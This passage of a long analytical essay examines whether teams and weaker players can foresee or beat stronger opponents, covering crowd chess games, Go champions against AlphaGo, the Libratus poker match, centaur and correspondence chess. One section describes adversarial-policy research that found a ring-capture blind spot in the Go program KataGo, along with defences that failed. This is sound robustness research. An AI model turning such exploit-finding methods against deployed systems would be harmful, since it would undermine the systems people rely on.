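The effect of advisers is hard to isolate because the strongest ones had the least time. Three leading grandmasters with a minute a move were losing after about 15 moves. The 2025 coaches were weaker but had a day a move, and their crowd drew. This fits the idea that a team needs time to turn good advice into a consistent plan. But the crowds that played Anand and Polgar also had about a day a move, and both lost in fewer than 30 moves. The 2025 draw was also not entirely due to the coaches, because the voters rejected their advice on the move that led to equality.

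Differences in the master's motivation are the hardest to observe. Kasparov and his helpers worked hard on the 1999 game. Carlsen won two Chess960 tournaments during the opening moves of the 2025 game, and because it was an exhibition, the draw did not lower his rating. He may have tried as hard as Kasparov did, but nobody has published how long he spent on the game. In the 2010 game, Carlsen took risks to entertain the audience and still won.

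After the 2010 game, Pruess suggested better tests. One was to let fifty masters rated about 2300 vote on moves and see whether they played like someone rated 2500, 2700 or 2800. He wanted them to play the general public first, then some grandmasters, and Carlsen only if they did well. Several games against opponents of known strength would give such a team a rating.

His other idea was a prize for predicting Carlsen's moves. Carlsen would play four grandmasters at once while viewers guessed each of his moves before it appeared. This would provide a count of exact predictions, which the voting games lack. If a few players of Carlsen's own strength also entered, their scores would show how many of his moves anyone could be expected to guess.

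## Teams of champions against superhuman Go and poker programs

In 1999 the World Team's strongest helpers were within about 250 rating points of Kasparov. In May 2017 five Go world champions faced a program that was probably about 1,000 points above any of them. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the opponent. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it.

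### Five champions against AlphaGo

The program was AlphaGo, made by Google's AI company DeepMind. It played at a summit in Wuzhen, China, mainly against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. On 26 May it played a team of Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang. DeepMind had announced this game in *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players* as a test of the program's "adaptability to their combined style".

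The champions played Black, which moves first. According to the American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017), they had a study board where they could try out variations and show each other ideas.

They had little time to do so, with two and a half hours for the whole game and then three overtime periods of 60 seconds. The team made 127 moves, so the main time came to about 71 seconds a move. Ke Jie had three hours and five overtime periods in each of his games, more than the five champions had between them. Zhou placed the team's stones during the main time. Tang took over in overtime and, by one unconfirmed account, was then working almost alone.

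The team resigned after 254 moves. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* concluded that combining five minds "did not create any chances", and suggested that playing five against one had put more pressure on the champions. Chen said the format was fun and "requires a lot of coordination and collaboration" (Google, 2017). Shi said the team had learned a lot from AlphaGo. Neither said that consulting had helped the team foresee AlphaGo's moves.

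Ke Jie, who was not on the team, did foresee one of AlphaGo's moves. After move 58, he pointed out a move that AlphaGo could play next, and the other professionals in the research room teased him about it until AlphaGo played it as move 60. If they had voted on what AlphaGo would do, they would have outvoted him. He had already lost to the program twice that week, which may have taught him something about its style. This is only one move, and people probably remembered it because it was funny.

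### The size of the gap

Ke Jie lost all three of his games. He lost the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and resigned the others after 155 and 209 moves. The first game was not necessarily close, because a win counts the same for a program whatever the margin. The team lasted more moves than Ke Jie did in two of his games, but the number of moves is a poor measure of resistance.

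DeepMind published a rating of 4,858 for the version of AlphaGo that played in Wuzhen, and 3,739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Winning four games out of five corresponds to a rating gap of 240 points, which puts Lee at about 3,500, roughly 1,360 points below the Wuzhen version. The highest rating any human had reached on the website Go Ratings by May 2024 was 3,877, which would make the gap about 980. The two scales aren't quite the same, and ratings from games between programs may exaggerate how far a program is ahead of people, so 1,000 points is only a rough estimate of the gap.

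At that gap, a single champion would lose 99.7% of the time, about as often as a club player loses to a grandmaster. If consulting made the champions 350 points stronger, as much as the commenter Steven's guess implies for a chess player given a partner and a day per move, they would still lose about 98% of the time. Their defeat is therefore almost no evidence about whether consulting helped. The players also may not have been trying their hardest, since Google reported that winning and losing "took the backseat" that day.

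Handicap stones, extra stones that the weaker side places before the game starts, would have made a better test. If one champion needed three stones to win half the games and a team needed two, the difference would measure the team's advantage over the single champion.

### AlphaGo as a partner

That morning, two other professionals had played each other, each with AlphaGo as a partner. Gu Li's team took Black against Lian Xiao's, and the partners on each team alternated moves. Each human had to continue plans that the program couldn't explain, so the game was an informal test of whether a weaker player can work out what a stronger one intends.

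The American Go Association, adapting DeepMind's report, wrote that the partners agreed with each other's moves but sometimes surprised each other. Gu also said that AlphaGo had played surprising moves. Agreeing with a move after seeing it is much easier than predicting it, and nobody seems to have asked the professionals to write down the moves they expected.

After move 198, AlphaGo offered to resign on Black's behalf, but Gu refused. White won 22 moves later. Gu may have thought the position was still playable, or he may just have wanted to give the audience a longer game.

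The result doesn't measure how well humans do against AlphaGo, because AlphaGo played on both sides. It also doesn't show how much a human partner weakens the program. That would require a match between a human-AlphaGo pair and AlphaGo alone.

### Four professionals against Libratus

In a poker match earlier that year, a human team had much more time and many more records of play to study. In January 2017, Jimmy Chou, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Daniel McAulay played 120,000 hands in 20 days against Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players hold hidden cards and can bet any amount up to all their chips. Each professional played alone during the day, and the four studied the records together at night.

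Libratus was designed to choose randomly among its options in calculated proportions, so even someone who knew its whole strategy could only have predicted the probability of each option. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*, Kim told Reddit users that humans usually have one or two bet sizes, while Libratus mixed "maybe 10 or 15".

Knowing the probabilities might not have helped the professionals much either. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain that Libratus approximated a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like this is a strategy that can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The professionals could win only by finding where the program departed from such a strategy.

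Les and Kim had succeeded at this in 2015, when they and two others beat an earlier program, Claudico. According to Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*, the professionals noticed that in one position Claudico often called with bad hands instead of raising, which gave away its weakness.

For a while the same approach seemed to be working against Libratus. After six days the humans had come within $50,000 of breaking even in play money, according to *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017). That night they agreed to re-raise on every hand, because they thought a particular size of re-raise would give the program trouble. They lost heavily, although Les and Kim also blamed bad luck.

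Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory $100 bet. Libratus also beat each of the four players individually.

Libratus's strategy changed overnight during the match. Beforehand, Brown and Sandholm had computed a strategy for a simplified game with a limited number of bet sizes. If an opponent made a different bet early in a hand, Libratus treated it as the nearest size in that strategy. This does little harm when a $101 bet is treated as $100, but it can be a real mistake when the bet is $150. Each night, a separate program picked three bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any size in the strategy. A supercomputer then calculated how to respond to them, and Libratus used the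 new responses from the next morning if they were ready. It didn't need them later in a hand, because there it calculated a response to the actual bet during play.

When the professionals attacked a weakness in Libratus, they also revealed where it needed repair. *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* (Aupperlee, 2017) quotes Kim as saying that the team was "literally one step behind Libratus every day". Whenever they thought they had found a weakness, either they were wrong or Libratus had already fixed it. Kasparov had a similar advantage in 1999, when he could read the World Team's forum.

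The players were often wrong because poker involves so much luck. Brown and Sandholm's figures for statistical significance imply that luck typically moved a day's result by about $110,000 in either direction. The players lost an average of $88,000 a day, so one day's total couldn't show whether a new plan worked. They also lacked the statistics displays they used when playing online. McAulay said that without the numbers "you don't know if you're being paranoid or not". Some players suspected that Libratus was adapting to each player's style, but Sandholm said it wasn't.

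It isn't clear how much the repairs contributed to the result. The humans lost about $8,000 a day in the first six days and more than $120,000 a day after that, but the failed re-raising plan, tiredness and luck could explain part of the change. The prize money may not have encouraged teamwork, because most of it depended on how much better each professional did than the worst of the four. This gave them a reason to keep good ideas to themselves, though there is no sign that anyone did.

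### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Claudico's opponents found its mistake by studying hands. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) automated the search for mistakes in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it ran KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's moves, instead of using the moves the adversary itself would choose in KataGo's place.

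The adversary first learned to get KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and repeated the training, and the new adversary found a more serious flaw. This adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human would easily see the danger. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until just one move before.

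The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million search steps per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware. But the adversary plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked as a beginner on a public server.

Another of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, is a strong player but far weaker than KataGo. He studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same server, a version of KataGo. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

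By the rating formula, 14 wins out of 15 would make Pelrine about 460 points stronger than a program that beats the best professionals, which he obviously isn't. The formula assumes that a player's strength is a single number, so someone who usually beats KataGo should also beat everyone KataGo beats. But the adversary beats KataGo and loses to novices, so no set of ratings can fit the results between the adversary, KataGo and novices.

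People had been using KataGo since 2019, including many professionals who practised and analysed their games with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaw. This large community missed in about three years what a machine search then found. After that, one person could win without any machine help.

Others have since used the idea to beat several more top programs. AlphaGo also trained by playing against itself, so the Wuzhen champions may have faced a program with the same flaw. Nobody outside DeepMind can check, because the company retired AlphaGo after the summit.

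### Repairs that didn't last

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary started winning again with a slightly different ring.

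*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two new defences. The first defence trained attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds. The second used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's type was causing the flaw. The table shows how often an adversary trained against each program beat it.

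| Program | Defence | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
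| Tseng and colleagues' new program | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the amounts of search and adversary training differ, but none of the defences stopped new attacks, although several made attacks require more computation. Tseng and colleagues also found a trick that doesn't use a ring, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. The trick won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, but at a lower search setting.

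Libratus was probably easier to repair than KataGo because each of its gaps was a particular bet size, for which a computer could calculate a response. KataGo has to learn a general idea from examples. A person who understands why one ring of stones is in danger can deal with other rings, but KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training and still misjudged new ones.

A thesis from December 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, cites the original attack and presents a faster way to find situations in which game-playing systems fail, without training an adversary. Faster searches could also help defenders, because finding the attacks in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them.

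### Foreseeing good moves and foreseeing errors

Yudkowsky's argument about Deep Blue implies a limit on how well a weaker player can foresee good play. But a player who knows that an opponent mishandles one type of position can predict its errors there without matching its skill in other positions. Pelrine only had to expect that KataGo would fail to save the ring in time, and he could do that without guessing its next move.

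An identical copy of KataGo would predict KataGo's next move better than any human could, but it would share KataGo's misjudgement and expect KataGo to win. Pelrine would predict fewer of the moves but get the result right. As in Vingean uncertainty, he was surer of the outcome than of the moves, but he expected the stronger player to lose.

The adversary did use predictions of individual moves, and more accurate predictions helped. Wang and colleagues looked at five games in which it had reached a winning position against KataGo and then lost the advantage. Its predictions had used KataGo's network but left out the search that KataGo does before moving. When the researchers simulated ten steps of that search, the adversary found the right move in two of the five positions. With 100,000 steps, it found the right move in all five. The Arbital version of the argument did not rule out this kind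 of machine-aided prediction. The result doesn't contradict Yudkowsky either, since anyone who can run a copy of KataGo could also play as well as KataGo by playing the moves it chooses.

A team can exploit an opponent's error only if the error recurs, the team has enough games or a copy of the program to discover the pattern, and the opponent stays the same long enough for the team to use it. The researchers had all of this with KataGo. The poker professionals had plenty of hands, but luck obscured the patterns and Libratus changed every night. The Wuzhen champions could study AlphaGo's published games but had only one game to test an idea. Kasparov probably missed a win with 38.h6, but that was a single mistake, and the World Team could not have predicted it from his earlier games.

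## Humans with chess engines against stronger opponents

Pelrine needed a computer to discover KataGo's weakness but exploited it without one. Many chess players have instead used a computer throughout the game. The British AI researcher Donald Michie suggested such partnerships in 1972, and Vernor Vinge took up the idea in a 1993 essay about machines smarter than people. Vinge wrote that programs could already beat almost every human, but that few people had studied how a human could use one to play even better. He proposed letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments.

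By then the German mathematician Ingo Althöfer had been running such a team for years. He called it 3-Hirn, or "triple brain". Two different programs each proposed a move, and Althöfer chose between them. In 1997 a version in which each program supplied a list of moves beat the grandmaster Artur Yusupov 5–3.

Althöfer was a club player rated about 1900, and Yusupov was rated above 2600. With a rating gap of 700, Althöfer could have expected about a seventh of a point from eight games if he had played alone. The programs probably account for most of the improvement, since they already played at roughly grandmaster level, and the match doesn't show how much his choices added. He only had to recognise a good move when one of the programs offered it, though he could never play a move that both had missed.

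### Kasparov and Topalov with the same help

In June 1998, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov, one of the world's best players, in León, Spain. Each had a computer with a chess engine and about an hour for each game. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess without engines. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, reports both scores and concludes that the engine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

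The two scores cover only ten games, so the large gap between the players may not have disappeared as completely as they suggest. If Kasparov was 100 rating points stronger in both matches and 40% of games ended in draws, he would have had about a 4% chance of winning 4–0 and a 25% chance of failing to win the six-game match. If he was 200 points stronger and 30% of games ended in draws, those chances would have been about 14% and 6%. No constant gap makes both results likely, so the engines probably did bring the players closer together, but ten games are too few to measure by how much.

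Kasparov's explanation is that an engine could show Topalov a reply to a tactical threat that he would otherwise have missed. Kasparov had the same help but needed it less. The León match therefore suggests that equal tools shrink the gap between two humans. It doesn't show whether a human with an engine can compete with something stronger than the engine.

Kasparov didn't think the games were especially good. The players had little time to consult their computers, and he called the experience as disturbing as it was exciting.

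### The amateurs who won in 2005

In 2005 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored a freestyle tournament, open to any mix of humans and engines. Entrants played online under pseudonyms and had an hour each per game, plus 15 seconds a move. They could consult any engine, book, database or grandmaster. PAL entered two versions of Hydra, its chess supercomputer.

*Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) reports that a team called ZackS won both the qualifier and the main tournament, each time by a full point. The qualifier had forty-eight entrants from twenty countries, and ZackS scored 6 out of 7. Grandmasters and other titled players joined for the main tournament, where ZackS scored 6.5 out of 8.

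The two Hydras went out at this stage. The 16-processor version played without human involvement and scored 3.5. The 32-processor version had some human help and scored 4, but its operators had installed new software two days before the event and hadn't fully tested it.

ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified ZackS, the winner of the $10,000 first prize, as two amateurs, Steven Cramton, rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, rated 1398. In the knockout rounds they beat the international master Jörg Blauert, the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev and finally the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated over 2600. All of these opponents had computers. Spectators had suspected that a grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, was behind the team.

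They explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers, mostly running the engines Shredder and Fritz. For each move they picked candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. Each player analysed different lines. When one found a strong line, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

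Stephen had also played over 10,000 engine games on the tournament's server, often to test openings, and knew which kinds of position each program misjudged. Calling the pair weak players is therefore a bit misleading, because they were unusually experienced at playing with a computer, even though they were weak without one.

### What the winners foresaw

Cramton and Stephen's notes record some of what they expected, so for at least one game we can judge their predictions separately from the result. Before the final, they studied Dobrov's past games and prepared for the openings he usually played. He surprised them with a different opening in the first game, which ended in a draw.

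Dobrov repeated that opening in the third game, and this time they had a plan. Most of Stephen's analysis dealt with a particular pawn move on Black's seventh turn. They reasoned that Dobrov didn't know the opening well and would probably play the standard reply if they gave him the standard position, which he did. After sixteen moves, they had more time on their clock than at the start, because of the extra seconds added per move, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes.

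Their later guesses were less successful. On move 19 they expected Dobrov to move his bishop, one of the top choices of both Fritz and Shredder, but he advanced a pawn. At one point they couldn't find any move that helped his position, so they had nothing to predict. They won the game anyway. They could predict Dobrov's choice from his habits and preparation, but the engines were a poor guide to what he would do in an unfamiliar position.

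A large group of spectators had the same problem when they tried to predict ZackS, even though they had much the same tools as the players. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), everyone watching the quarter-final on the server agreed that ZackS would play 30.Re1, because their engines recommended it. ZackS moved the other rook instead and played Re1 three turns later, when the move was much stronger.

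### How much one tournament proves

Kasparov concluded from the event that weak humans with a machine and a better process are superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, to strong humans with a machine and a worse process.

ZackS scored 12.5 points from 15 games before the knockout rounds, about what would be expected of a player rated 280 points above its average opponent. This is fairly strong evidence that the team was good, but the evidence that it was better than the grandmasters' teams is much weaker. It beat Dobrov's team 2.5–1.5, with one win and three draws. ZackS was also probably losing the second game of its quarter-final, by its own account.

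Some team had to win, and if all eight quarter-finalists had been equally strong, each would have had a one in eight chance. Even with only a 40% chance in each match, ZackS would have won all three about one time in sixteen. Kasparov's comparison between good and bad processes also depends on knowing the losers' processes, and most of the quarter-finalists wouldn't describe theirs.

Before the semi-finals, ChessBase concluded nearly the opposite, that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest combination, because six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. But about three quarters of the main tournament's entrants had come in directly, as titled players or leading computer teams, so six places out of eight may only reflect their share of the entrants.

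The series ran to eight events by 2008, and neither lesson holds for all of them. A team using the engine Hydra won the second, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. Vasik Rajlich, an international master who wrote the engine Rybka, won two of the others. Cramton and Stephen didn't win again, though ChessBase lists Cramton as the eighth qualifier for the last final. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reports that a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first in a 2007 qualifier with 112 participants. People who knew engines well did well in these events, which supports part of Kasparov's claim, but his ranking of amateurs above computers and grandmasters describes the first event better than the series.

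### A correspondence master against Hydra

Hydra was also the opponent in one of the few direct tests of a human with engines against a stronger machine. Its rating passed 3000 in 2004, according to Günes and Lutz. That year it began a correspondence match with Arno Nickel, the grandmaster who later lost to the Chessgames.com team. Each side had 20 days for a game plus two days for each move, and Nickel could use engines. He won the first two games after six months. Nickel won the match 2.5–0.5, according to his biography on Chessgames.com.

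Hydra examined about 40 million positions a second. In an interview with Lutzenberger published in *Adams can beat Hydra!*, Nickel called such numbers "completely meaningless" in quiet positions. He argued that once the program had evaluated a position wrongly, calculating more deeply wouldn't correct the error. Crafty had the same problem in the queen endgame of 1999.

*Nickel - Hydra* contains Nickel's notes on one of his wins, written while the game was fresh in his memory. They show him predicting Hydra's play by limiting the moves it was likely to choose. If he made a routine move with his rook or queen, he expected Hydra to free its position with one of two pawn advances. He moved a knight instead to provoke a different pawn move, which would close the centre and let him attack on the kingside, and Hydra made that move.

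A few moves later Nickel thought Hydra should push the pawn in front of its king to break up his attack. He had worked out long variations in case it did, but Hydra never pushed the pawn. As with 38.Rd1 in the World Team's game, he overestimated his opponent by expecting the best move.

Nickel's result against Hydra is probably the clearest success for a human with engines against a stronger machine, but it covers only three games. In *Das Fernschach lebt* he describes a match against six anonymous engines, in which he was losing 3.5–1.5 with one game unfinished. His combined score is 4 points out of 8. That total isn't a meaningful measure because the engines were different, but it makes the Hydra score look less typical.

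### An old engine and a grandmaster against Stockfish

In 2014 Tyson Mao and Jesse Levinson tested whether a grandmaster could still make up the difference in strength between two engines. Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster, used the 2008 version of Rybka in four games against the much newer Stockfish 5. A month later Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, played two games on similar terms. Each player had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Rybka ran on an old laptop in Nakamura's games, and Stockfish ran on an eight-core desktop without an opening book or tablebases.

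We can use the ratings to estimate how each team's engine would have scored without a human, and compare that with the team's score. Naroditsky (2014), in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, puts Rybka at about 3050 and Stockfish at 3290. With that 240-point gap, Rybka alone would score about 20%. Klein, in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"*, puts the gap in the second match at about 200 points, which implies a score of 24% for the engine alone.

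| Human with Rybka | Rating gap between the engines | Points Rybka alone could expect | Points scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naroditsky | 240 | 0.8 of 4 | 0.5 of 4 |
| Nakamura | 200 | 0.5 of 2 | 0.5 of 2 |

The two grandmasters scored a combined 1 point from six games with Rybka's help, while Rybka alone would have been expected to score 1.3. There is no sign that the grandmasters added anything, but six games are too few to rule it out. If each had made Rybka 100 rating points stronger, the expected total would have been about 2 points, and scoring only 1 would not have been very surprising. Rybka's slower computer may also have made the real gap in strength larger than the ratings imply.

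In the first game, Naroditsky foresaw an advance of Stockfish's kingside pawns that his engine, Rybka, completely overlooked. Rybka also badly underestimated another pawn move. Naroditsky lost that game and reached a draw only in the fourth, after giving up on winning.

In his second game, Nakamura may have missed a draw because he acted on a prediction about Stockfish's plans. He had closed the position so thoroughly that neither side could easily make progress, and chess rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. On move 115 he pushed a pawn to prevent an attack he had foreseen, which opened the position. He explained that Rybka's analysis showed Stockfish preparing the attack and put Stockfish ahead by nearly a pawn. The push left holes around his king, and he resigned on move 147. We can't know whether Stockfish would have broken through if he had waited.

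Nakamura then played two more games without Rybka but with Stockfish missing a pawn. He scored half a point in those as well.

### Scoring the moves instead of the games

Results of single games depend heavily on luck and on the opponent. Kenneth Regan, who had found 35.Kh1 for the World Team, tried to avoid this problem by grading moves instead. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he used the engine Stockfish 4 to analyze each position to a fixed depth, then compared its top move with the one the player chose.

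Regan used three measures. The first is the percentage of moves on which the player and Stockfish agreed. The second is the average error. If Stockfish rates its own choice at +0.50 pawns and the player's move at +0.30, the error is 0.20. The third scales errors down when one side is well ahead, because players make larger mistakes in such positions. The error averages exclude positions where either side led by more than three pawns.

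Regan compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years, counting only performances of at least 100 moves. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have taken about half the places at the top of the rankings. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by agreement with Stockfish, but slightly less than half of the top places when they were ranked by either of the two error measures.

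The rankings by error are probably a better guide to strength than those by agreement, because a player who picks a different but equally good move loses credit for agreement but makes no error. Agreement measures how often Stockfish 4 predicted the exact move played. Most of the performances it predicted best were by humans with engines, which is odd if the humans were contributing ideas that engines wouldn't have. The teams may just have checked their moves with several programs and chosen the move that most of them ranked first.

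Time limits favoured the engines in part of the comparison. The engine-only games with the lowest errors came from a testing group that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves. Freestyle players had between 60 and 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds a move. An earlier version of Regan's study used Rybka to evaluate play, but many freestyle teams had played with Rybka, so he repeated the work with Stockfish to remove that bias.

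A limitation that is harder to remove is that Stockfish 4 spent at most about 20 seconds on most moves. Regan argues that such brief analysis can still detect differences in quality, just as a net with large holes can be used to compare how many small particles are in two bodies of water. That seems right for ordinary mistakes. But if a human chose a plan whose benefit appeared 30 moves later, Stockfish would probably mark it as a small error, and the method would miss the kind of contribution Nickel thought he had made against Hydra.

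### The same players with and without engines

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) is a later study of who does well in these events. The researchers identified 112 people who had played in centaur or engine tournaments and collected their ordinary games as well. In engine tournaments, humans choose and adjust a program beforehand, but it plays the moves by itself. The researchers estimated how a player's ordinary rating affected the chance of winning or losing, instead of drawing, after allowing for the opponent's rating and other factors.

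| Event | Games | Effect of one rating point on winning | Effect of one rating point on losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 4,929 | +0.0048 | -0.0040 |
| Centaur | 905 | +0.0001 (p = 0.80) | -0.0009 (p = 0.04) |
| Engine | 122 | -0.0208 (p = 0.60) | -0.0273 (p = 0.78) |

Each coefficient is the change in the log odds of a result relative to a draw. An extra 100 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning rather than drawing by e^0.48, or about 1.6, in human games, but by only 1.01 in centaur games. The only clear effect in the centaur games, with a p-value small enough that chance alone would rarely produce it, is that stronger players lose slightly less often. The engine events had too few games to show much.

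Krakowski and colleagues call the remaining effect of rating negligible, at 0.01 percentage points per rating point. But for a player rated 500 points above another, this means a loss rate about five percentage points lower, which could matter in a tournament. The effect in human games is about nine times as large, so engines removed most, but perhaps not all, of the advantage of ordinary chess skill.

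Players with stronger engines didn't get better results either in the 499 centaur games for which the researchers knew the programs' ratings. Anyone could download a top program cheaply or for free, so entrants probably differed little in engine strength.

Differences between the human players still mattered. The researchers gave each player a separate rating based on past results in centaur events. A rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points. Predicting centaur results from earlier centaur results is slightly circular, so the researchers also looked at how many different engines each player had used. Players who had used more engines lost less often.

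The study found no relation between players' ordinary ratings and their centaur ratings. It found a negative relation only in engine events, based on 84 observations and with a p-value of 0.06. Because this part of the study compared each player with himself or herself over time, it suggests that a player's rating in engine events tended to fall as the player's ordinary rating rose. People often summarise the study as showing that good chess players make bad centaurs, but this result does not show that grandmasters did worse than amateurs.

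The list of winners supports Kasparov's view better. The researchers could trace the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments, and ten had studied computing or data science. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1,994, the level of a strong club player. The best players of ordinary chess had mostly stopped entering by then, so the list doesn't show that they would have lost.

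In the same study, draws made up 39% of human games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. Large mistakes were about a sixth as common in centaur games as in human games. If both sides avoid large mistakes, a player who understands the position better has fewer chances to win.

### Correspondence chess runs out of winners

In correspondence chess, this trend is nearly at its limit. The international federation allows engines, and a game can last for years. Hans Berliner, who won the world championship in 1968, finished it with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship in 2022 with two wins and no losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error (Edwards, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*).

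The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 of its 136 games drawn. The other ten were wins only because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. Tani (2025) reports in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that ten people shared the title. The organisers had trouble filling the 34th final and started it with 15 players instead of 17. The next one was due at the end of 2026, but Tani proposed delaying it until 2027 because there might again be too few willing players.

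Results like the final's are common. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts draws at around 98% in many tournaments. He helped organise an event that began in November 2025 and uses a new scoring system. A player who draws while ahead in material gets more points than the opponent, so both sides have something to play for when neither can win.

Edwards has described a game from before this happened, when humans could still improve on an engine's choice. The engines of the time gave the highest score to a line that won a pawn, but it led to an endgame in which the extra pawn was useless because the opponent could block every route forward. Edwards instead chose a rook move whose advantage was too far ahead for the engines' search to reach, and he won in 77 moves.

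He tried something similar in the championship final, after engines had improved. His plan against Sergey Osipov was to make Black advance one pawn step by step until White's rooks could break through on the other side. The pawn did not reach b5 until move 71. He believed he could force it one square further, but the manoeuvring would have taken more than 50 moves, and Osipov could have claimed a draw first. He changed plans, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

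Edwards still sees a role for judgement when an engine rates several moves almost equally. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he writes that it would be "daft" to accept the top-rated one automatically, and recommends studying how grandmasters have handled similar structures. His advice may well give the opponent harder problems, but it rarely produces a win because the opponent's engine solves nearly all of them.

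These draws show how well engines help a player avoid losing. Someone with a current engine and days for each move can find a sound reply to almost anything. But both sides have the same kind of help, so few correspondence players now face a much stronger opponent.

### Liability or invisible contribution

The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that humans in these teams soon become a liability. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts his argument, which says that the centaur era lasted "barely a decade" in chess and a year at best in Go. Branwen criticised Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen for treating centaurs as a reassuring model for the future of work when, in his view, engines were obviously going to keep improving. The pair game at Wuzhen could not settle his claim about Go because both teams included AlphaGo.

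A human who knows when to interfere can't make an engine worse, because the human can always play the engine's move. But one who overrules the engine ten times and is right four times could easily do harm. The human also uses time that the engine could spend searching. Showing that a perfectly disciplined partner would do no harm doesn't answer Branwen's claim, which is about how people actually behave.

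Some evidence from after the PAL series supports his view. In a 2017 freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, an engine playing alone finished first and the best centaur came third. Naroditsky's and Nakamura's results also fit his view, although their teams lost mainly because Stockfish was stronger than Rybka. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, however, argues that the centaur remains the strongest player in the world because of opening analysis built up over years. ChessBase sells the software for doing this, and the article gives no match results to support the claim. A machine could also use stored analysis without a human at the board.

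A more serious objection to Branwen is that nearly perfect play would hide whatever humans still add. Suppose 98% of games are draws and a human's help is so good that the team wins all the others. The team would score 51%, a rating advantage of only seven points. In a world final with 16 games per player, it would win about one game every three finals. A human could evaluate many positions more accurately than the engine and have almost no effect on the results, because the engine's move would have drawn anyway.

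By the same objection, the correspondence draws don't support Branwen's word "liability", because results that can't reveal a useful human can't reveal a slightly harmful one either. They do support the weaker claim that in chess, with current engines and plenty of time, the human makes almost no practical difference. That claim probably matters more to someone who only wants to avoid losing.

Games that start from unbalanced positions would give a better test, because fewer of them end in draws. Engine tournaments already use such openings, and a commenter in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) pointed to a correspondence event that had adopted them. But both sides in that event are humans with engines. To measure what the human adds, a team would have to play the same engine running alone, on equal hardware, once with each colour from every starting position.

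## Experiments on groups, thinking time and instruction

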